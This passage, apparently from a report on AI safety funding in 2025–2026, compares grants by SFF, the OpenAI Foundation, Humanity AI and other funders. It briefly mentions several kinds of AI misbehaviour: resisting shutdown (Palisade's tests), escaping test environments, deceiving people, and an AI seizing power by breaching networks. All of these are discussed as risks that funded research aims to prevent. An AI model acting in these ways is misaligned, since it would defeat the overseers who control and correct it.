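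The eight grants of $1 million or more total $11.3 million, about a third of the round. Each was for general support of an organisation or programme, so its category depends on the recipient's agenda.

| Recipient, 2025 | Recommended | Main work | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2.04 million | forecasts of AI progress | fieldbuilding |
| AI Policy Institute | $1.64 million | polling and advocacy on AI regulation | governance |
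| MIRI | $1.61 million | campaign for a halt | governance |
| SecureDNA | $1.50 million | screening of DNA orders | misuse safeguards |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1.31 million | online forum and conference venue | fieldbuilding |
| Palisade Research | $1.13 million | tests of AI hacking and resistance to shutdown | half misuse safeguards, half superhuman-alignment research |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $1.02 million | policy research | governance |
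| PIBBSS | $1.01 million | research fellowships | fieldbuilding |

Of this money, 39% goes to fieldbuilding, 38% to governance, 18% to misuse safeguards and only 5% to alignment research. The alignment share comes entirely from splitting Palisade's grant between categories. Palisade is the hardest to place because it studies dangerous capabilities mainly to show the public and policymakers how people could lose control of AI. If its whole grant were counted as governance, alignment research would receive nothing among the eight. In Coefficient's largest recent grants, by contrast, most of the money went to alignment research.

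SFF also funded alignment research in 2025, but in smaller amounts. By a rough count, $4 million went to technical groups and individual researchers. The largest of these grants was $919,000 for FAR AI, including a $719,000 matching pledge. Resilience work got very little. SFF recommended $30,000 for ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster. That was less than the $40,000 Speculation Grant ALLFED had already been awarded. The few recipients concerned with present harms included the Center for Humane Technology, with $468,000, and a laboratory for responsible AI at Cornell University, with $170,000.

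The evaluators recommended more funding than Tallinn's budget could cover. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists further recommendations for other donors.

### The 2026 round and its three tracks

The 2026 main round was nearly twice as large as the 2025 round. As of October 15, SFF had recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants to 114 organisations, averaging about $550,000 per grant. Tallinn's share was $34.10 million, almost the same as the 2025 total, so Moskovitz's $29.03 million accounts for practically all of the growth.

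SFF is less independent of Coefficient than it was, because Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Coefficient, now supplies 46% of SFF's main round. SFF's choice of projects remains more independent than its funding, since its evaluators don't work for Coefficient.

Since 2024 the evaluators have been divided into three tracks. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* assigned six evaluators to the Main Track, which had the largest budget and was meant to support many values at once. It assigned three to the Freedom Track to look for work that prevents AI from concentrating authority. That track's objectives included meaningful free speech, privacy, private property, and the right of self-governing territories to regulate technology differently. It assigned another three to the Fairness Track to look for work that gives poorer countries more say over AI, resists monopolies,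 and prevents conflicts and abuses of power arising from discrimination.

SFF separates freedom from fairness because, in its view, American-style left-right party politics tends to treat them as opposites, and a panel seeking consensus might neglect both. SFF's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) also connects the two values to extinction, arguing that a society's commitment to them will affect how people develop AI. On that reasoning, a grant against discrimination could help prevent catastrophe.

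The results departed widely from the estimates in both years. All figures in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Evaluators | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6–12 | 14.97 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom Track | 2–4 | 13.99 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness Track | 2–4 | 1.80 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| Synthetic Mean | none | 3.58 | none | 10.40 |
| Total | 10–20 | 34.33 | 14–28 | 63.13 |

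Judging by its 2025 figures, SFF probably spent less than half of its 2026 money on freedom of speech and similar causes. Evaluators in every track can fund any eligible application. In 2025, those in the Freedom Track recommended $13.99 million, while applications aimed at freedom alone received $1.11 million from all the tracks together. MIRI's heavy backing came from the Freedom evaluators, who also supplied $1.0 million for PIBBSS and $749,000 for RAND, neither of which is mainly a civil liberties organisation. Even in the Fairness Track, the largest recommendation was $318,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies policy for advanced systems.

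A track's total is therefore better evidence of which evaluators the Funders trusted than of how much they valued the cause it is named for. The Freedom Track had only three evaluators, so a donor's high opinion of one of them could shift many millions of dollars.

The grand total exceeded SFF's estimate, which is weak evidence of growing alarm because SFF usually estimates low. The *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* page covers eleven rounds from 2019 to 2024. Most exceeded their estimates, and none fell short. In the first half of 2023, SFF distributed $21 million after estimating $10 million.

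Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, conceded in September that the company had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators in the 2026 round. The company had declined to handle some grants that evaluators recommended. It had also consulted a panel of nine outside organisations on 30 to 35 disputed proposals, and its earlier messages had wrongly implied that the panel could veto them. In October SFF withdrew one researcher's grant over public statements it found objectionable. Human judgement after the simulation thus affected the results more than the mathematics might suggest, though the available totals don't show by how much.

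Tallinn and Moskovitz are also backing Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses a redesigned version of the S-Process to make decisions faster. At its launch in July 2026, Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million for the first round. As of November 1, the platform expected the first round to grant about $45 million but had not published a list of recipients. It aims to run a round every month.

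### Tallinn's priorities and the grants

Tallinn publishes a list of philanthropic priorities to guide the evaluators. Manifund sorts these priorities into two kinds. The first would restrict AI through data centre certification, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, veto committees and off-switches. The second would set good examples of AI use, such as assisting human intelligence or healthcare. It also includes positive moralities, safety specifications and controls built into hardware.

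Off-switches and speed limits make most sense for someone worried about losing control of AI. Liability and labelling rules would help against much smaller harms, including ones that already occur. The list is therefore consistent with a belief in extreme risk, but it doesn't show that Tallinn expects no mid-scale harms.

SFF's round announcements are blunter about extinction, though they give no probability. The 2026 announcement warns that AI "could entirely replace the human species" if people are careless. It cites a statement, signed by heads of leading AI companies and prominent researchers, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The announcements are in the organisers' words and can't be treated as a numerical estimate by Tallinn.

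The 2025 grants match the list's restrictive aims better than its constructive ones. By a rough count, at least $11 million of the $34 million went to organisations that work mainly on policy, nearly three times as much as went to technical alignment research. None of the eight largest grants was for healthcare technology or for AI that assists human thinking. A few small grants came close to the constructive aims, including $149,000 for the Meaning Alignment Institute, which tries to base AI systems on what people find meaningful.

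Tallinn has pursued some priorities outside the main rounds. In 2024 a separate SFF round gave $4.1 million for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", devices in AI chips that could enforce rules about how people use the chips. SFF has since announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between rival AI laboratories. Before a model's release, the inspectors would look for security failures such as leaks or a system escaping its test environment. Tallinn has pledged at least $5 million to the prize, and up to $5 million more if other donors contribute.

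A third example is a 2026 round on human self-enhancement, which SFF hopes will help people keep pace with AI. The round has an estimated $2–4 million, as do two others on climate change and animal welfare. SFF had not announced results for any of the three by November 1.

The match between priorities and grants is only moderate evidence of what Tallinn believes. Evaluators may fund projects outside the priorities and sometimes do, according to SFF's answers to applicants as reposted by Granted AI, a grant-search service. Tallinn still chooses how much to trust each evaluator and can change the final amounts, so he has at least accepted a portfolio in which policy work far outweighs alignment research. The 2026 total is harder to interpret as evidence of his views because it includes Moskovitz's money and reflects both donors' preferences.

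### Other funders with catastrophe in view

Several other funders concentrate on severe risks from AI but disagree about which problems to work on. Most publish less than SFF does, and their 2026 figures are a mix of targets, ceilings and guesses. The figures below are as of November 1, 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60 million | $200 million | target in hiring material since removed |
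| Macroscopic | $30 million | up to $100 million | planned ceiling for all causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no annual figure | about $100 million | plan in an August job posting |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not yet launched | about $10 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Manifund's estimate |

Longview mainly advises wealthy donors on which grants to make, so much of the money it directs is theirs. Its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. It also runs a fund for nuclear weapons policy and has had a private fund for digital minds. Small donors could give to its Emerging Challenges Fund, which raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. The average was less than $700 per person. Longview is now closing that fund, and its advisory service seeks donors who give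 at least $1 million a year.

Astralis, based in the United Kingdom and Sweden, pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees. It funds AI safety and governance capacity in Europe and Asia, including China. The foundation said in August that it had "mobilized" more than $60 million in 2026, a figure that may include money raised as well as granted. Its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, both of which SFF also funded in 2025.

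Most of this is governance work, as is a joint call from Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic that closed in October. The call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), offers around $10 million for projects on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Such countries supply parts of the chip industry, for instance, and could serve as neutral inspectors if the United States and China reached an agreement.

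Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, funds a more unusual mix of work on preventing misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and AI welfare. Work on cooperation addresses the risk that systems acting for different owners could threaten or exploit one another. The outcome could be terrible even if each system did exactly what its owner intended, so alignment research on a single system would not prevent it. AI welfare concerns harm to the systems themselves, in case they have experiences that matter morally. It fits none of the four spending categories, which all concern harm to people. Manifund's table lists Macroscopic's full $100 million ceiling, which also covers animal welfare and democracy, so the table probably overstates its AI safety giving.

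Jan Beckers is distributing his €50 million through the GTR AI Safety Fund, which opened in September 2026. The fund supports people working on loss of control, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and concentration of power. It also covers AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour, which few catastrophe-focused funders mention. Research on these effects is relevant to people who expect smaller harms to accumulate into a collapse, but it could also help a school decide how much its pupils should rely on chatbots. The fund has not published its grant sizes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the €50 million will go to work on gradual effects.

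Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds mostly university researchers. Its first $10 million for AI safety went to 27 projects, and it now runs the programme under the name "Science of Trustworthy AI". In 2026 it issued three calls for proposals, on trustworthy AI in general, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and safety when many AI agents interact. Google DeepMind and three other organisations joined the third call, which offers up to $10 million in total. By November 1, Schmidt Sciences had named no winners for any of the three calls, and its decisions on the first two were late. The foundation also contributes to the Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute. Safety is a small part of its AI work, which focuses more on beneficial uses and on speeding up progress in the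 technology.

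## The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme

The OpenAI Foundation gets its wealth from an AI company that it also controls. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and later set up a business under the nonprofit. In October 2025, after long negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit's board kept control of the business.

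At the end of 2025, the foundation held OpenAI shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, about $167 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The shares amounted to about 26% of the company in October 2025 (Νιάκα, *OpenAI Foundation*, 2026). The foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets, and its holdings have probably gained value since, because investors put money into OpenAI at higher valuations during 2026. The nonprofit had little cash to begin with, starting 2025 with $14 million in available funds.

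### Pledges, approvals and payments

The foundation's largest figures are promises, and some of them overlap.

| Date of the figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience | pledge with no deadline |
| March 2026 | at least $1 billion over the next year, all programmes | pledge |
| September 29, 2026 | over $750 million | approved |
| September 29, 2026 | nearly $200 million | paid out |
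| December 4, 2026 | $1 billion over the previous eight months | approved |
| December 4, 2026 | several hundred million dollars | paid out |

Manifund took the September figures from the press. The December figures come from 东方财富网's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026), a news item on a Chinese financial site. Together, they suggest that the foundation approved about $250 million in roughly two months. It has reached $1 billion in approvals with more than three months of the year left, though payments are well behind.

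The two pledges can't be added together because they overlap. In a March note, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote that the first year's $1 billion covers life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes, and includes early spending towards the $25 billion. At $1 billion a year, the larger pledge would take 25 years to fulfil even if every dollar counted towards it. The $25 billion equals about 15% of the foundation's holdings at the end of 2025.

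Press coverage has added to the confusion. Fortune's headline for the Associated Press story on the March pledge tied the whole $1 billion to jobs that AI might destroy (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). Taylor gave no separate figure for jobs or for resilience.

Even on the strictest measure, the nonprofit's grantmaking grew from $7.6 million in 2024, as Beaty reports, to about $41 million in 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 money went to community groups, since one set of community grants announced that December totalled $40.5 million.

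### The June 2026 strategy

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, heads the resilience programme. He set out its strategy in June 2026 in *Resilience in the age of AI*. He writes that the early OpenAI team believed a good outcome for society depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment. The foundation still calls alignment critical and central to its work, but now considers it "only one part of the puzzle". The other parts are independent research, public infrastructure, coordination across the industry and new fields of expertise.

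That is a notable change of mind for an organisation whose founders held the older belief. The foundation may still think alignment matters as much as it used to. OpenAI and its rivals already pay their own alignment researchers, so a charity may do more good by paying for things that companies have little reason to build.

Zaremba argues from the history of fire and electricity that AI will need layered protection, built in years instead of decades. Fire burned down cities until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes. Electricity caused fires and electrocutions after Thomas Edison's power station began lighting Manhattan in 1882, and some cities debated giving it up. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing laboratories and a national electrical code made it safe enough for a child to use.

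Zaremba uses "resilience" to describe both hydrants, which limit a fire once it has started, and wiring codes, which stop one from starting. The programme's name therefore covers much more than help in withstanding or recovering from harm, and its grants could fall into any of the four categories.

The strategy is to pick areas with both "large, near-term risks" and a chance of immediate impact. In AI policy, "near-term" often refers to harms already occurring, but Zaremba applies it to engineered pandemics that have not happened and to models that might escape human control. The phrase describes timing and does not indicate how likely the foundation thinks the worst outcomes are.

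### What each area would pay for

Bio-resilience is meant to prevent engineered pandemics. Since attackers could use AI to make many different pathogens, Zaremba prioritises measures that work against all of them. For example, air cleaning can work against an airborne pathogen that nobody has identified, whereas a stockpiled vaccine protects against the disease it was made for. The money would go to prevention, detection and defence. Prevention means keeping dangerous materials, equipment and expertise away from attackers, so it counts as a misuse safeguard. Early detection of outbreaks, protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures are resilience in the narrow sense.

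Much of this is also in Coefficient Giving's biosecurity plan, including the protective equipment. A respirator stockpile could absorb both budgets, but the two funders would need to coordinate in a small research field with few good teams. In July, the OpenAI Foundation hired Dan Wattendorf to lead this area.

The foundation added cyber-resilience to its programme between March and June. Taylor's note had listed only biosecurity, model safety and effects on children as the first areas. The foundation expects to put significant resources into securing organisations that matter to society but have less to spend on defence than large companies do. A small water utility, for example, may run the same vulnerable software as a bank without anyone on staff to update it. AI can also help defenders by finding and patching flaws. Zaremba also wants to prepare for the new kinds of security problem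 that more general AI will bring. Protecting the utility is resilience against mid-scale harm. Preparing for the new problems could also help prevent catastrophic harm, since an AI system trying to escape its developer's control would probably have to defeat computer security.

AI model safety is the area closest to the concerns of Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Zaremba describes models that "break out", deceive people or pursue goals beyond their design, and thinks the problem will grow as systems approach and pass human-level intelligence. The foundation would fund independent bodies to evaluate models, public infrastructure for verifying that deployed models are safe, and alignment science. The alignment science would count as superhuman-alignment research where it concerns systems more capable than people. An evaluation could also belong in that category if it tests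 for deception, or under misuse safeguards if it tests for help with weapons. The OpenAI company has separately donated to the UK-led Alignment Project.

The fourth area, effects on young people, aims to reduce near-term harms. Its first grants are meant to fund independent research on how AI affects children's learning, development and relationships, including where it helps. Zaremba wants the findings to lead to safety standards for any company's products and to guide schools and parents. This work has almost no overlap with the other three areas; a finding that chatbots make teenagers lonelier, for example, would be valuable but of very little use to alignment researchers.

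The programme's staffing gives some idea of its progress. In August the OpenAI Foundation told applicants that much of the organisation was still to be built. By November 1 it had publicly named three people in AI resilience, according to Manifund, and was advertising for a programme officer for model safety. It had taken down an advertisement for a director of formal methods, the field that uses mathematical proof to check that software behaves as specified. It may have filled the post or changed its plans.

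### Resilience beside the other programmes

In June, Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and would soon share them publicly. The other programmes have announced these sums in 2026:

| Programme | Announced in 2026 | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | over $225 million | some named |
| AI resilience | over $130 million, being finalised in June | no published list |
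| Community groups | $50 million | all 163 named |
| Jobs and economic impact | no figure in the March note or June strategy | not stated there |

The life sciences total combines $100 million, announced in April at the launch of a programme on Alzheimer's disease, with later grants for scientific data. According to *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), these later grants exceed $125 million and will pay for datasets that any researcher can use. One project will test how well AI can predict the spread of drugs through the body. Another will buy and publish the regulatory files of abandoned drugs so that later teams can learn from the failures. This work could save many lives, but it would do so by spreading AI's benefits, so it falls outside the four categories of harm reduction.

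Most of the community money falls outside them as well. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists unrestricted grants to legal-aid offices, arts groups, local newspapers and similar organisations that are exploring AI. A legal service in California is testing AI for client intake, and a jazz workshop in Nashville plans to make its concert archive searchable. A separate $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation will help cities use AI in public services.

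Resilience accounts for about a third of the roughly $405 million in the table, and life sciences for more than half. Those shares are uncertain because the table is incomplete. According to Manifund, the foundation had announced $815 million across all programmes by late September, about twice the table's total. The rest may include jobs, civil society work and further resilience grants. If resilience had received nothing more since June, its share of the $815 million would be about 16%. Manifund estimates that the foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, but nobody can check that figure against individual grants.

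Counting jobs funding as resilience spending could also change the totals. In a footnote, Zaremba describes AI's economic effects as part of the broader resilience agenda, though large enough to need their own programme. A future total for "AI resilience" might therefore include wage insurance or retraining, and could grow by hundreds of millions of dollars with no increase in funding for respirators or alignment.

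The promised list of resilience grants had not appeared by November 1, nearly five months after the strategy, and none seems to have followed by early December. The foundation's December statement gave only totals for the whole organisation. At the start of October, the OpenAI Foundation homepage still linked to the June strategy as its latest resilience news, while the life sciences link led to grants announced in September. The delay may have innocent causes, since contracts take time and some biosecurity recipients may not want attackers to know what they are doing. But without a list, outsiders can't tell whether model safety is getting $10 million or $100 million. The foundation also has no application route for AI safety work, so researchers can't infer its preferences from a call for proposals, as they can with Coefficient.

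### OpenAI's own cyberdefence commitment

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI, the company, made a $1 billion commitment separate from the foundation's pledge of the same size. It promised subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, along with training and technical support (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). The scheme, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, starts with American water utilities, electricity grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits. OpenAI planned to extend it to partner countries within weeks.

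The offer is meant to build resilience among users much like those in the foundation's own cyber plan. But help in kind is hard to compare with a grant. Suppose a utility receives access with a list price of $100,000, and running the model costs OpenAI $30,000. The company could reasonably report either number. The utility might have preferred to spend $100,000 on an engineer, and if it builds its defences around one supplier's tools, it may have to pay the full price later. For a utility with no defences, the offer could be worth more than the list price, especially if AI-enabled attacks spread as fast as OpenAI expects.

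The company also runs a biodefence scheme, described in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, published in May. The scheme offers vetted developers and US government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for work in biology. Counting either scheme among the foundation's grants would mix product access with charitable money.

### The case that resilience is neglected, and the reply

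In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. If they are right, there is still time to build defences, and good reason to start with the institutions that change slowest.

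Resilience also has the advantage of not depending on AI developers. A safeguard in one company's model fails if an attacker can get a similar model elsewhere, but an air filter works whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or no AI at all. It also works if forecasters were wrong about which danger would come first.

The budgets of other AI safety funders partly support the claim that resilience is neglected. Coefficient's largest recent AI grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round put little or nothing into resilience, though much of Coefficient's biosecurity programme is resilience work. Health agencies and ordinary businesses also pay for disease surveillance and computer security for reasons unrelated to AI. Resilience is clearly a small part of AI safety funding, but it is harder to say whether society as a whole neglects it. The answer probably differs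 by area, for example between bank security and hospital air filters.

One objection is that resilience can't help if people permanently lose control of AI. Cities could write fire codes after fires because the survivors were still in charge, but nobody would be in a position to write new rules after a permanent loss of control. Those who worry most about this outcome would rather fund prevention, and some fear that talk of resilience will make governments less willing to restrain AI development.

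Two funders could agree on the size of the risks and still disagree about where to spend the next dollar. Suppose, using invented figures, that over ten years a mid-scale disaster has a 20% chance of happening and would cause 100 units of damage, while permanent loss of control has a 1% chance and would cause 10,000. The expected losses are 20 and 100, so loss of control is the bigger problem. Resilience spending that halves the damage from the mid-scale disaster would reduce expected losses by 10 units, and so would alignment research that lowers the chance of losing control from 1% to 0.9%. The funders could still disagree if one thinks alignment research could achieve twice that reduction and the other thinks it would achieve nothing.

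Resilience might also make loss of control less likely. An AI system trying to seize power might need to break into computer networks, disrupt electricity or release a pathogen, and good defences would make each of these harder. If these defences cut the chance of a takeover by a twentieth, they would save another 5 units in the example. People who hold the bimodal view would put this benefit near zero, because they expect that a system capable of taking over would find a way no defender had considered. The benefit is more plausible if AI systems become more capable gradually, since early attempts might then come from systems that ordinary defences can stop.

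The reply is stronger against a strategy of resilience alone than against the foundation's, because model safety is one of the foundation's four areas and is supposed to address the failures that society might not survive. How much protection this provides depends on how the $130 million is split, which the foundation has not published.

### Conflicts of interest

The foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value. A 1% fall from the 2025 valuation would cost it $1.67 billion on paper, more than the minimum it pledged for a full year of grants. Yet in two of its four funding areas, it would pay for research that might find that OpenAI's models deceive people or harm children. This conflict of interest could affect which studies the foundation funds, even if it never suppressed a result. For example, it could fund studies of schools in general but none of ChatGPT, and outsiders would have trouble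 noticing.

Published criticism has mostly concerned the broader question of whether OpenAI still serves its charitable mission. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who specialises in nonprofits, told Beaty that people tend to ask whether the wealth goes to a charitable objective, but that it is equally important whether the product itself serves humanity. Elon Musk, an early backer, sued the company, alleging that its leaders had betrayed the mission in pursuit of profit. Beaty also mentions lawsuits that allege AI chatbots have worsened mental health crises, an issue directly relevant to a programme about young people.

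The two organisations also overlap in staff and supplies. Zaremba co-founded OpenAI, whose models the programme's grantees may test. An advertisement in the OpenAI Foundation's *Open roles* is for someone to manage the resilience team's partnership with the company, including access to models and computing power. That person would also deal with other suppliers. Safety researchers need such access, which is often hard to get, but a grantee that relies on OpenAI for computing power has one more reason to avoid offending the company.

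The foundation has answered part of this. It describes its community fund as "product-agnostic", meaning that recipients may choose any AI tool or none, and its grants to them are unrestricted. Zaremba's strategy promises independent research and testing but has no rules for keeping them independent of OpenAI. A spokesperson said in December that the foundation will use its shares to support its mission of making AI benefit everyone. The foundation could also point out that it controls the company, so its board can order a safety change instead of funding a critic to ask for one. In September it added Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, to that board. His appointment may improve the foundation's decisions about safety, but its income still depends on the company's success.

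Coefficient treats its own investments differently. In October, according to Manifund, it announced that it and Good Ventures will by default give their shares in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies its AI policy grants might affect. The OpenAI Foundation could hardly give away everything it owns and still pay for $25 billion of grants, but it could sell shares over time and invest the proceeds elsewhere. It already controls the company with about a quarter of the shares, so its power seems to depend more on the legal terms of the 2025 restructuring than on the size of its holding.

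## Humanity AI and foundations that fund work on present harms

Humanity AI is a coalition of ten American foundations that want people outside the AI companies to have more say over the technology. It launched in October 2025 with a pledge of $500 million over five years. The members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. Several are best known for other causes, such as the arts (Mellon and Doris Duke) or inequality (Ford).

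The MacArthur Foundation's launch announcement for Humanity AI lists five issue areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Its examples of security are driverless cars and automated credit decisions, not the cyberattacks or weapons that the word usually refers to in AI policy. Members must make grants in at least one of the five areas, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025), so a foundation can belong without spending anything on security.

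### The pooled fund and aligned giving

Members contribute to a pooled fund managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that administers grants for other donors. They also make "aligned" grants from their own budgets, with input from the group, according to Fast Company's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*.

Humanity AI's announcements do not give the share of the $500 million that will go through the pool. The Packard Foundation's *Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors* grant list shows $2.3 million over five years for Humanity AI. If all ten members paid that much, the pool would hold $23 million, less than 5% of the pledge. Some members probably pay more, since Humanity AI announced $18 million from the pool in its first year of grantmaking. Even at $18 million every year, the pool would distribute only $90 million over five years, so most of the pledge probably consists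 of aligned giving.

Aligned giving is hard to track because outsiders can't easily tell an additional grant from one that a foundation would have made anyway. Humanity AI promised "new investments" in its launch announcement, but its members already funded work on technology and society. In September 2026, for example, Mellon awarded Emory University $1.8 million for research on ethical AI (Emory News, *Mellon Foundation awards Emory $1.8 million to expand ethical AI research*, 2026). Humanity AI has not said whether every such grant by a member counts towards the $500 million.

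### The first grants

In May 2026 Humanity AI announced "more than $18 million" in pooled grants, but it had awarded only $8 million. The other $10 million was for an open call that had not yet begun.

Members of Humanity AI published different versions of *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Omidyar Network's version (2026) lists seven organisations receiving $500,000 each and the Mellon Foundation's (2026) lists nine, but both introduce their lists with "include", which signals that they are partial. The Ford Foundation's version lists all ten. Those ten grants total $5 million, and an eleventh, for a project called AI Civics, adds $3 million, making $8 million. Ford's figure of 12 grantee organisations fits this list if it counts both AI Civics partners, Data & Society (the research institute that leads the project) and the Digital Public Library of America.

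AI Civics is meant to give communities a voice in how people build and use AI, and will start with meetings in libraries around the country. Data & Society (2026) presents it as a response to people who want accessible ways to help govern AI.

MacArthur has separately announced $10 million in aligned grants, all of it to eight listed recipients. The table sorts both sets of grants by stated purpose, in millions of dollars.

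| Category | Pooled grants, May 2026 | MacArthur's aligned grants |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldbuilding | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Governance | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Near-term harm mitigation | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Superhuman-alignment research | 0 | 0 |
| Misuse safeguards | 0 | 0 |
| Resilience | 0 | 0 |
| Outside these categories | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 8.0 | 10.0 |

Only 14% of the combined $18 million counts as near-term harm mitigation. That seems low for funders so concerned with present harms, but it is because the sorting rule lists policy work and training separately. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which lobbies for civil rights online, counts as governance, as does the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's campaign to halt superintelligence. AI Civics counts as fieldbuilding because it is mainly public education. Moving it to governance would shift $3 million and leave the four main categories unchanged.

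The three pooled grants classified under near-term harm went to TechEquity, Student Defense, and the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice. TechEquity's grant is for holding technology companies accountable for economic harms, Student Defense's is for guidance to colleges adopting AI, and the Center's is for accountability and repair after digital harms, including ones people have already suffered. The pooled grant that fell outside the categories supports Kinfolk Tech, which uses art and technology to preserve collective memory.

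No grant in either set has catastrophic harm as its stated purpose. The closest is MacArthur's $2 million for the AI Now Institute's work on national security and AI. AI Now mainly studies corporate power and accountability, but research on military AI could bear on very large disasters. The Council on Foreign Relations received $500,000 to analyze "consequential AI issues", and its researchers could choose to include severe risks. Members sometimes fund work on catastrophic harm outside the coalition, as Packard did with its two grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

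AI Now, Data & Society and the Pulitzer Center, which trains journalists to investigate AI, appear in both sets of grants. Together they lead projects worth $7.5 million, about 42% of the combined total, though Data & Society shares its part with the library partner.

### The open call

The $10 million call opened on September 10, 2026, and accepts applications until October 21. It covers three of the original subjects: education; labour and the economy; and the humanities, arts and culture. It omits democracy and security, so a proposal about either would have to fit under one of those three.

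Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million, lasting up to three years, for projects in which the people most affected set the goals. Projects might involve writing rules for AI, building AI that a community controls, or resisting AI that the community does not want. One example in the call is a coalition of workers challenging surveillance on the job. The call excludes projects that mainly conduct research, teach people to use AI tools, or promote particular products.

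Where a project uses AI models, the call favours ones whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) are public, to reduce dependence on models that companies own. Many people who fund misuse safeguards would worry about public weights, because developers cannot recall them and users can remove the protections. This concern matters little for the small models that a union or museum is likely to need, but it would matter more if the preference for public weights shaped members' views on regulating the most capable systems.

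In July, Humanity AI appointed its first executive director, Beth Goldberg, who had spent eight years leading research and development at Jigsaw, a Google technology incubator.

### Comparable programmes

The European AI & Society Fund has pooled foundation money for similar work since 2020. It raised €10 million from 18 funders in 18 months and has awarded €13.6 million to organisations in 27 countries since it began, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. Its *Our impact in 2024* records €3.5 million in new grants that year. Humanity AI would spend more than 20 times as much per year if it met its pledge evenly, though this compares a pledge with money already awarded.

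European grantees often work on a specific harm or law. Homo Digitalis has challenged AI surveillance of citizens and borders in Greece, and the Croatian union Novi Sindikat has campaigned for platforms to recognise gig workers as employees. The fund also supports lawsuits and enforcement of the European Union's AI Act, a legal tool that American groups mostly lack.

In the United States, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation committed $75.8 million to AI grants in 2025, more than nine times Humanity AI's first pooled round. But not all of that money goes towards protecting people from AI harms, because the foundation's "AI for public purpose" portfolio also includes beneficial uses of technology, such as tools for modelling carbon in the ocean. The same caution applies to the OpenAI Foundation's community grants, and to a plan by the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and others to spend $1 billion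 over 15 years on AI tools for public defenders, social workers and similar professions.

### Why these funders choose present harms

Humanity AI's members talk mostly about who should make decisions about AI. At the launch, MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, objected to leaving those decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them". Michele Jawando, who heads the Omidyar Network, said, "AI is not destiny, it is design". In Siegel Endowment's *Who Controls AI?*, the endowment's president, Katy Knight, calls AI's future a "democratic challenge" rather than a technical problem for engineers. By contrast, most of Coefficient Giving's largest grants pay for technical research.

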